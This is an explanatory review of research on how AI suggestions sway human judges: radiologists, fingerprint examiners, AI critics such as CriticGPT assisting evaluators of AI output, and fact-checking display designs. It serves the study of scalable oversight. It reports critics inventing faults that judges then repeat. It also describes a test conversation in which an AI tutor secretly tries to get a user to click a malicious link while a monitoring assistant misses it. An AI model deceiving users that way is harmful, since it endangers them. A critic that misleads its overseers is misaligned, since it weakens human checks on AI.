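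In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, which can be fatal if it bursts in the brain. The researchers chose 20 brain scans, including ten on which the software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Nine radiologists read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without.

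| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly: suggestion right / wrong | False alarms rated "certainly not" an aneurysm: without AI / with AI | Follow-up MRI scans advised for false alarms: without AI / with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% / 19.8% | 63.3% / 23.3% | 9 / 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% / 24.8% | 60.0% / 46.7% | 7 / 9 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% / 45.5% | 63.3% / 63.3% | 8 / 6 |

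In the aneurysm experiment, the AI's marks significantly changed only the inexperienced radiologists' judgments. These three radiologists rated the AI's false alarms "certainly not" 19 times out of 30 without the marks but only 7 out of 30 with them, and the marks led them to recommend more than twice as many follow-up MRI scans. A doctor who moves from "certainly not" to "likely not" still thinks there is no aneurysm, but may no longer be willing to send the patient home. So a changed impression can affect what people do even when their verdict stays the same, if a small doubt is enough to make them act.

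An AI's suggestion can also change what people do without changing what they think. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences.

The same software also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and 100% with it. Every group read scans faster with the AI. The very experienced radiologists saved about 36 seconds per scan and showed no sign of being misled.

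The mammogram results are less reassuring about experts, since even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But those figures compare images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, rather than readings with and without help. Part of the gap may therefore exist because right suggestions improved accuracy, so the figures don't measure over-reliance. The aneurysm experiment did compare the same radiologists with and without help, but it had only three in each experience group. Its false alarms were also normal features, such as a loop in a blood vessel, that specialists may have learned to recognise.

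*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, compared people's accuracy before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Across all participants, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much when the AI was right (13.0 points) but lost twice as much when it was wrong (9.6 points). These losses are much smaller than the gaps in the mammogram experiment, perhaps partly because participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion.

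### Removing scores and shuffling the list

If scores and rankings influence examiners, laboratories could hide them. The Dutch national police already hide candidates' names from fingerprint examiners. Gibb and Riemen report that the force was also considering removing the scores and shuffling the lists, but wanted more research on how this would affect search outcomes and the examiners' work.

Shuffling works best if examiners know about it, because they then have no reason to favour the first print. When Dror and colleagues rearranged their lists, false identifications were still more likely near the top, presumably because examiners assumed that the software had put the best candidate there. A secret shuffle would lead examiners to favour a random print instead. This might still prevent some false identifications, because a ranked list puts the closest lookalike at the top, where it has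 the most influence. But it would not help examiners identify a true match that landed at the bottom.

Shuffling the list discards useful information. Gibb and Riemen imagine an accurate system that puts 95% of matches in first place. Suppose that each list has 15 candidates including the match, that the other 5% of matches are spread evenly over the lower places, and that the examiner stops on finding the match. The examiner would need an average of 1.4 comparisons with a ranked list and eight with a shuffled one. Shuffling would add no comparisons in laboratories that require examiners to compare every candidate, because their examiners would already be making them all. The ranking saves time by letting examiners concentrate on the top of the list, but Gibb and Riemen worry that this will also lead them to neglect or skip the candidates below.

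Howard and colleagues mention a form of hybridisation in which the examiner decides without seeing the algorithm's result, and a third party then combines that decision with the result. This would let the result count towards the final conclusion without influencing how the examiner sees the evidence.

Even with these measures, examiners still know that a machine selected everyone on the list. Stewart and Kukucka therefore suggest adding a few candidates who could not have committed the crime, such as similar-looking people who died before it happened. Examiners would have more comparisons to make, but if they picked one of these candidates, the laboratory would know they had made a mistake and could use such mistakes to estimate its error rate.

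## Do AI critiques help judges find real faults, or make them see faults that are not there?

A critique names particular faults that a judge can check, unlike the similarity score given to an examiner. If the critique of the bridge sentence is that 1882 was the year work began, not the year the bridge opened, the judge can look up the opening date. This should make a critique safer than an unexplained verdict. But a critique is also one-sided. A critic (an AI trained to find faults) may complain even about a perfect answer, whereas the assistant that Jain and colleagues tested could call a sentence accurate.

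### How a critic learns, and how its text reaches the judge

Research on AI critics that help human judges began largely with two OpenAI studies. In one of them, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to imitate people's written criticisms of short summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. They made the model write a criticism even when the summary was perfect. They also trained it to estimate whether there was anything to criticise, and whether people would find a given criticism helpful.

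In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained a planted bug.

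When CriticGPT is in use, a search procedure produces 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of s + k × n, where s is the second model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages it criticises, and k is a number the developers choose. A higher k gives longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. The number of alleged faults a judge sees therefore depends partly on the developers' choice of k.

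The two studies also had different defaults. In 2022, the suggestions appeared in a list, and one entered the judge's answer only if the judge clicked a button to copy it. In 2024, the judge's form was already filled in with CriticGPT's critique, and judges had to delete whatever they disagreed with, so any criticism they didn't examine stayed in their answer.

### Lower ratings are not always better ratings

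Saunders and colleagues asked paid judges to list every fault they could find in a summary and then rate it from 1 to 7. Judges who saw an AI critic's suggestions listed about 50% more faults. They edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they used, which could mean the suggestions were well written or the judges didn't examine them closely. With the suggestions, judges found at least one fault in 78% of AI-written summaries, up from 54% without them, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

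Judges also listed more faults when they received more suggestions. In an earlier trial, they listed 0.74 faults per summary with no suggestions, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. The additional faults may be real ones that unaided judges missed, or judges may accept more doubtful suggestions when they see more suggestions.

To find out which, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a planted fault. The writers later checked whether the judges had found the planted fault, and whether the other faults the judges listed were valid. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it and is not in the study.

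| Misleading summaries | Without critic | With critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges who found the planted fault | 27% | 45% |
| Share of listed faults that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid faults listed per summary | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The critic helped judges find real faults, including ones that a person had tried to hide. But the judges also listed more invalid faults, because the total rose while the share that were valid stayed about the same. These summaries were all bad, so the experiment couldn't show how invalid faults would affect the rating of a good one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a bad answer.

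Even if the critic had made judges harsher for no good reason, the effect on training might be small. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends mostly on which answers people rate above others, and if every rating fell by 0.7 points, the order would stay the same. It matters more whether a critique lowers the ratings of bad answers more than those of good ones. Saunders and colleagues had first asked judges to compare answers, and measured their accuracy against the combined opinion of five unaided people. Critiques written by people made a single judge more accurate, but the gains from the model's critiques were small enough to be due to chance.

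An experiment with translations gives stronger evidence that lower ratings can be better ones. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark the errors in German translations and score each one out of 100. Some started with unmarked text, and others with errors already marked by a system based on GPT-4. The system's marks raised the number of errors translators recorded per passage from 0.45 to 1.63 and lowered the average score from 81.8 to 76.7. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a "priming effect", in which the marks drew attention to the bad parts of a translation.

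The lower scores nevertheless agreed more closely with a separate set of expert annotations than the unaided scores did. The translators also exercised some judgement, deleting the mark in 28% of cases where the system had marked a single error, though sometimes only to mark a slightly different stretch of text. The system's marks can therefore prime judges and still improve their judgement, at least when most of the marks are sound.

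### Invented bugs

The contractors who worked with CriticGPT had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up. They often left CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own.

Other contractors then rated the finished critiques without knowing who had written them. They marked whether each critique missed a serious problem, and whether it contained an invented bug or a "nitpick", a complaint too trivial to matter. People working alone produced the fewest nitpicks and invented bugs, CriticGPT alone produced the most, and people using CriticGPT fell in between. People using CriticGPT covered serious problems much more fully than people working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT alone.

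McAleese and colleagues found that people who worked with the AI critic included more false or trivial complaints in their final critiques than people who worked alone. Contractors let some of these complaints through even though they could delete any comment and had most of an hour. The paper emphasises that people removed some of the problems the critic made up, but the comparison with people working alone is more important for contextual bias.

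One of the published examples shows why critiques might make judges see faults that are not there. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir_old". CriticGPT correctly identified this as insecure. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which "ignores potential use-cases needing write or other file accesses", although the task did not require these. A judge who has just confirmed the first criticism has some reason to trust the second.

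These ratings measured critiques rather than verdicts. The code used to compare people, CriticGPT and the two together already had known bugs, so an invented bug would rarely have made a correct verdict wrong. McAleese and colleagues measured verdicts in a smaller experiment, using difficult programming problems and pairing a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors saw critiques of both and had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution without running the code. The critiques did not significantly help them choose correctly.

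Half of these solutions passed the tests, so this is one of the few experiments in which judges saw critiques of apparently faultless work. The critiques caused no clear harm. But the critic was an early version that could rarely spot the real bugs, so its critiques may have given judges little reason to prefer either solution.

### Answers that someone had already called flawless

The CriticGPT researchers ran the critic on a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

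The gap of 18 percentage points does not measure the effect of the critique alone, because the two groups of answers were different. The 24% comes only from answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If the critic is better than chance at finding faults, those answers contained more real faults than the rest, and judges would have marked more of them down even without seeing the critique.

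An invented example shows how much this could matter. Both versions have 1,000 "flawless" answers, and a second judge without a critique would mark down 60 of them, or 6%.

| | Critic reports a problem in 250 answers | Critic reports a problem in all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked down without a critique | 60 of the 250 (24%) | 60 of the 1,000 (6%) |
| Marked down with a critique | 60 of the 250 (24%) | 240 of the 1,000 (24%) |
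| Extra answers marked down because of the critique | 0 | 180 |

In the first version, the critic picked out exactly the answers that a second judge would have marked down anyway, and its critiques changed no judgments. In the second version, the critic's selection played no part, and its critiques caused the whole increase. Both versions produce the published figures of 24% and 6%. Both effects probably contributed, since a critic can select bad answers and also explain what is wrong with them.

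A fairer comparison would have a second group judge the same selected answers without the critiques. That would show how many verdicts the critiques changed, but not whether the new verdicts were more accurate. Some of the 180 extra answers in the second version could have had real faults that the first person missed, while others could have been sound answers that a persuasive critique led a judge to think were faulty. To tell these apart, someone would have to check independently which answers were faulty.

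The result is still useful to a developer looking for bad training data, because re-reviewing the selected answers turned up problems four times as often. If most of that increase came from how the answers were selected, not from the critiques, the developer could get much of the benefit by sending those answers to a second judge and withholding the critique, at least at first.

### When every judge reads the same critic

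McAleese and colleagues warn that although critics may remove some human biases, "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Combining ratings does not remove an error that the judges share. If they all use a critic that wrongly complains about a particular programming style, they are likely to mark down code written in that style, and training will discourage it.

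In the translation experiment, both the GPT-4-based marking system and the translators who used it ranked GPT-4's translations first out of thirteen sets. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model as the assistant. GPT-4 may simply have been the best translator, but they advise using different models for translating and marking.

Judges may agree more because an AI critique helps them find real faults, or because they all accept the same false ones. With the AI's marks, the correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. Zouhar and colleagues read this as a sign of better annotation, and the closer match with expert annotations supports that reading. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a very small study of academic peer review, found a similar rise in agreement. Four people who worked from the same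 AI critique gave a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The smaller spread doesn't show that the four scores were more accurate.

### Faults that the critique leaves out

A critique can also mislead by drawing attention away from faults it doesn't mention. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers to review them. Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions: working alone, starting from a ChatGPT review they could edit, or starting from a perfect review that the researchers had written but presented as automatic.

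| Average per review | Working alone | ChatGPT's review | Perfect review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issues in the review supplied | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the developer's final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |

Developers kept most of what ChatGPT reported. Tufano and colleagues put the share at 89%, although the averages in the table suggest about 81%. Reviews written with ChatGPT's help were longer, but developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults with or without it, even though ChatGPT's review already contained 42% of them on average.

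The developers found almost none of the 58% of faults that ChatGPT missed. If they had found half of them, the total would have been about 71%, though that calculation is too optimistic because faults that ChatGPT missed may also be hard for people to find. The developers concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. Those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone. Failing to look elsewhere is an error of omission, which is one form of automation bias.

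Most of the additional issues were minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's other complaints 1.6. One of these complaints was about a lack of comments in code that was already easy to follow. The developers who kept such points filled their reviews with things that hardly mattered, though they weren't necessarily seeing faults that didn't exist. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the developer has submitted their own.

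The translation experiment suggests that this narrowing of attention has limits. Zouhar and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with nonsense that the AI's marks did not cover. Translators marked the nonsense 71% of the time when they had AI marks elsewhere in the text, and 56% of the time when they had none. But nonsense is easy to notice, while Tufano and colleagues had avoided planting obvious faults. Translators with AI marks also scored the damaged translation below the original less often, 76% of the time compared with 86% for those without marks.

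### Newer critics and the missing experiment

Current AI critics still report faults that are not there, though less often than earlier ones. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers, including GPT-6 Luna and Qwen 3.8 Flash, on programs labelled correct. After a further check of the labels, the reviewers wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they gave something closer to a critique, explaining the problem and proposing a fix. The study involved no human judges, so it measures how often judges might see a false critique, but not how they would respond.

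The same study shows how hard it is to confirm that work has no faults. Before the researchers corrected the labels, the reviewers appeared to reject 41.9% of programs labeled correct with a verdict alone and 60.7% with an explanation and fix. Many of those programs had real defects. Some of ChatGPT's "flawless" answers probably had defects too, so persuasion may not fully explain the 24% figure.

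Developers who deploy critics now worry a great deal about false alarms. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI team describes a successor to CriticGPT that reviews all of the company's proposed code changes. The team accepted that it would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. If p is the probability that a comment is right, they want comments that maximise

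p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false one wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making if p, the probability that it is correct, is above 0.375. If checking takes 60 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described dismissing an AI's comments on Trębacz's own code, then discovering after an hour's work that the AI was right. Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code is correct. A judge who is short of time may therefore accept or reject a critique without really checking it.

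At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the AI's comments. This suggests that many comments are useful, but an author can also change sound code to satisfy a mistaken comment. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review that finds nothing as proof that the code is safe.

An AI critic's mistakes, including false alarms, can also lead people to ignore it. Translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks just before a passage in which it had missed obvious nonsense, and 73% just after. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), one developer recalled that an early review bot was so "noisy" that people ignored it. In the accompanying survey, 56% of developers said they dismissed or flagged inaccurate AI comments, but 45% often saw AI comments that the code's author had not responded to. Judges who have learned to ignore a poor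 critic may therefore rely on it too little, while others still rely on it too much.

Most recent research on people using critiques does not measure false accusations. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried an AI review that appeared at the start and an AI that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the review at the start, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, but the comparison did not measure accuracy.

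*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) measured accuracy on mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. One AI model answered 46% correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached the right answer 53% of the time, and people who judged AI critiques of its answers did so 56% of the time. The overall gain is encouraging, but it could hide cases where a false critique turned people against a correct answer, just as an assistant's overall benefit can hide over-reliance.

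No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have deliberately shown human judges false critiques of faultless answers and counted how many answers they then marked down. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, still cites the 2024 experiment by Tufano and colleagues as its evidence against trusting AI reviews too much. Researchers could build a better test from *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which provides solutions in which people have marked the known errors. There is good evidence that critiques help judges find real faults and some evidence that judges repeat invented ones, but no measure of how often a false critique lowers the rating of a good answer.

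## Does it matter whether the assistant shows a verdict, its reasoning or only evidence?

A critique combines an accusation with reasons and sometimes quotations, so it's hard to determine from an experiment on critiques which part influenced the judge. Jain and colleagues could separate the parts by showing different portions of their fact-checking assistant's output to different groups of judges and comparing how often each group was right.

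### The sentences and the judges

The test sentences came from real conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers, three per sentence, labelled 1,918 of them accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the correct answer. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written fact-checks. Its confidence score measured how often its repeated runs agreed.

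In the first wave, 475 crowd workers judged the sentences without help. Individual judgements were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, but it did much worse when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

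A developer would most want people to judge those 280 sentences, but an assistant seems least likely to help there because it is less accurate on them than the people it assists.

### Ten displays

For the second wave, the researchers divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone. Another saw the assistant's search results. A third saw the search results and the "evidence", meaning the quotations the assistant had selected.

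Six groups saw different combinations of three components: the evidence with the assistant's reasoning, its verdicts, and its confidence score. The combinations ranged from only an overall verdict to the full output. The last group saw a simple form of debate, made up of two full outputs without confidence scores, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and one with arguments that it was inaccurate. All the groups with an assistant read warnings that the assistant's information could be misleading.

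The table covers the 280 low-confidence sentences. Where the paper's text gives no percentage, "better" or "worse" means a statistically significant difference from the group without help. The 45% does not appear in the paper but can be calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What the judges saw | All sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
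| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Overall verdict | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Evidence and reasoning | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | no clear change | 84% | worse |
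| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

A chart caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the breakdown by whether the assistant was right is consistent only with 67.3%. Showing evidence therefore raised accuracy by six points, rather than the four implied by the caption.

The judges who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points where it was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong. That loss is over-reliance, and it barely shows in the overall average. Judges who saw only evidence gained less, eight points, but had no loss.

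One likely reason is that an assistant can find useful pages and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose it quotes two sources on the Forth Bridge, one saying that work began in 1882 and the other that trains first crossed in 1890. A judge who sees only the quotations has to work out which date answers the question. If the assistant adds that "sources confirm the 1882 date", it has already chosen the wrong date for the judge.

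The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together is better established than the benefit of showing evidence. The losses from showing both were far too large to plausibly be due to chance. But if none of the nine forms of help had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would differ from the baseline as much as evidence did. Evidence was also not significantly better overall than most of the other displays, including search results alone.

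It is harder to say whether a verdict does damage by itself. Jain and colleagues found a significant loss when judges saw a verdict with a confidence score but not when they saw a verdict alone, and concluded that judges over-rely on a verdict when something else accompanies it. But at least one display without a significant effect had an estimated loss almost as large as that of the verdict with a confidence score, so the experiment doesn't support a sharp distinction between displays with and without a significant effect.

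The debate display avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help judges when the assistant was right. Judges may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

All the forms of assistance made judges slower, and search results alone slowed them the most without making them more accurate. Extra time therefore doesn't explain why evidence helped. Evidence may have helped because the assistant chose the quotations, so judges didn't have to find the relevant lines themselves.

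A bonus for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance. The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for judges who were right at least 80% of the time. Among unaided judges, the bonus raised accuracy from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the assistant got wrong. Judges who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided judges with the same bonus.

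### When a fuller display would be better

Showing evidence alone worked best on sentences where the assistant was right only about 60% of the time. A fuller display would do better with a more accurate assistant.

The break-even point follows from the table. Let r be the share of sentences on which the assistant is right. Compared with evidence alone, adding reasoning and verdicts gains 86 − 79.3 = 6.7 points where the assistant is right and loses 64 − 45 = 19 points where it is wrong. The fuller display is better on average if

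6.7r > 19(1 − r),

which means r must be above about 0.74. This assumes that judges would treat the assistant the same way on easier sentences, which the experiment didn't test.

Even above that point, judges who saw the fuller display would catch fewer of the assistant's errors, so average accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing a display if the aim is to catch those errors.

### Combining human and AI ratings

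Jain and colleagues' hybridisation used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the judges' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. With unaided judges, this raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. The gain, about 30 more correct verdicts, is small because the judges' advantage of about 11 points over the AI applied to only 15% of the sentences.

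The researchers then collected more ratings from judges who saw search results and evidence. These judges' majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and the combined accuracy of people and the AI rose to 91.3%. That was higher than the accuracy of the AI alone, people alone or the AI combined with unaided judges. It is one of the few realistic demonstrations that people and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone, even when the AI is more accurate than the people.

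The evidence may not account for the whole gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the aided ratings came later and people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so a threshold set in advance might give slightly lower accuracy.

Later attempts on other tasks have gained less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu and colleagues combined human answers with GPT-5-mini's answers to questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception by AI systems. The best rule for combining them was right 69.3% of the time, against 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence did little to identify those items. On the deception items, its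 confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that choosing between human and AI judgments could improve accuracy, but they found no reliable way to choose. Their 416 judges worked on 3,957 items related to AI safety. A perfect rule for choosing between people and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model, the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below using whichever of the two was more accurate on its own.

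### What changed with practice

In their last wave, Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of judges and tested four conditions on all 1,918 sentences. Unaided judges' individual judgements were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference on those sentences. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Combining the AI's verdicts with majority votes gave the following results.

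| Ratings combined with the AI's, final wave | Accuracy on all sentences |
| --- | --- |
| Unaided judges | 90.3% |
| Judges who saw search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Judges who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Judges who saw the full display with confidence | 88.9% |

This makes it less clear how much of the earlier 91.3% was due to evidence. In that round, individual judges with evidence were right on 75.1% of the low-confidence sentences, barely more than the 74.1% for unaided judges in the last wave. Practice could account for most of the improvement. The 91.3% also came from majority votes that combined more ratings per sentence than those in the last wave, which tends to make a vote more accurate.

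Judges who have learned to find good sources need the assistant's quotations less, but a wrong verdict can still mislead them. This would explain why the benefit of evidence disappeared while the harm from the full display remained. But learning may not explain all of the improvement, because people who were bad at the task or disliked it may have been less likely to return.

Many of the judges who got this practice had worked without help at least some of the time. People who always have an assistant might learn less. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, people discussed news items with an AI and then judged new items without it. Their accuracy just after using the AI fell from week to week, but their accuracy at the start of each session showed no comparable decline. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that the study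 had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. Boredom with the task could have caused the same decline.

### Showing two or three possible answers

An assistant can also offer several answers and let the judge choose. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini give its two likeliest answers to each question, with a short explanation of both. They tested this on the items where the model was least confident and reported results for 122 of them. Individual judges were right 28.4% of the time without the suggestions and 38.3% with them, while the AI alone was right 37.7% of the time.

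| | Items | Without suggestions | With two suggestions | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

The researchers call this pattern over-reliance because the suggestions helped significantly only where the AI was right. It isn't over-reliance under the definition used by Jain and colleagues, because these judges did slightly better with the suggestions than without them even where the AI was wrong. Any useful adviser helps more when it is right, so the smaller gain where the AI was wrong doesn't show that the suggestions did harm.

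The slight gain is possible because "AI wrong" refers to the model's main answer, and the second suggestion was sometimes correct. The data are consistent with anything from a true loss of about two points to a gain of nearly 13, but not with a loss like the one Jain and colleagues found.

When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. That is heavy over-reliance if it is measured by how often people accept wrong advice. But unaided judges were right on fewer than one in five of these items, so most people who took a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong anyway.

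Averages can also hide harm on particular items. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence items in the wider set, most unaided judges were right, but most judges who saw two wrong suggestions were wrong. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each majority came from only a few people. Xu and colleagues noticed that the items included tedious puzzles, where a suggestion offered a shortcut, and questions about humour, where people might have done better to trust their own judgement.

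Shi and colleagues tested a similar display without limiting it to the AI's least confident answers, and accuracy did fall below the baseline. Judges saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers hid the model's confidence and shuffled the candidates so that judges wouldn't defer to the first one. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the majority answer of three judges was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On items that Sonnet got right, help raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it.

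When the list included the correct answer but the model ranked a wrong one first, judges seldom picked the correct one. On one set of items about deception, only 11% of those who picked from the list in this situation chose correctly. They couldn't see the model's ranking, so they weren't just deferring to it. The wrong answer may have had a more convincing rationale, or it may have been a mistake that people were inclined to make too.

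In a second form of assistance, a Gemini model divided each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The majority answer was right on 21.8% of the items that Gemini got wrong, down from 36.2%. On one set of questions, the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Dividing a task this way can also leave out the question that judges are supposed to answer. In one conversation studied by Xu and colleagues, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link, but the assisting model's ten subtasks were about gardening and none covered whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious.

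These losses are large, but Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between conditions are observational and don't show that the assistance caused the losses. They sorted items by the answers a model gave when working alone, which could differ from the suggestions the judges saw. On two of the eight datasets, including the one with the largest fall in accuracy (26.3 points), the model working alone could search the web but the assistant could not, so the suggestions may have been worse than the sorting implies.

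### Reasoning in place of checking

Several experiments have tested how explanations affect judges. An early one, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared search results with AI explanations among 80 crowd workers checking claims. The workers relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that participants couldn't check for themselves. High school graduates judged AI answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw either the text the model generated while working on the problem or an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer.

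| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and the model's working | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and a defence of it | 75% | 58% |

The second column of percentages is calculated from the paper's other figures. Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that such explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 points, but acceptance of wrong ones rose by two to five points, which could easily be chance with 25 people in each group. The explanations seem to have carried some information, even for people who couldn't solve the problems. But they didn't help participants reject wrong answers, and participants still accepted more than half of those.

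Agreeing with a conclusion can also stop people from examining the argument for it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's verdict tended to trust it even when its reasoning contained errors, and those who trusted it more found fewer of the errors.

Explanations may also discourage judges from looking at the available evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers an AI verdict on each of eight claims, along with the AI's confidence and two documents that they could open on the same screen. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Participants who saw no explanation opened all the documents at a rate of 83%, compared with 57% for those who saw the verdict explained and 55% for those who saw the uncertainty explained.

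Less checking didn't lead to clearly worse decisions. Participants chose to use a wrong AI verdict 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, but the differences were not significant. Some participants found errors by comparing the explanation with the documents, which suggests that showing reasoning is less risky when the evidence is one click away. But everyone had both the evidence and a verdict, so the experiment can't show the effect of either one.

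Placing the documents on the same screen probably mattered too. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Judges who have to leave the page to check a quotation may rely on the assistant's account of it instead.

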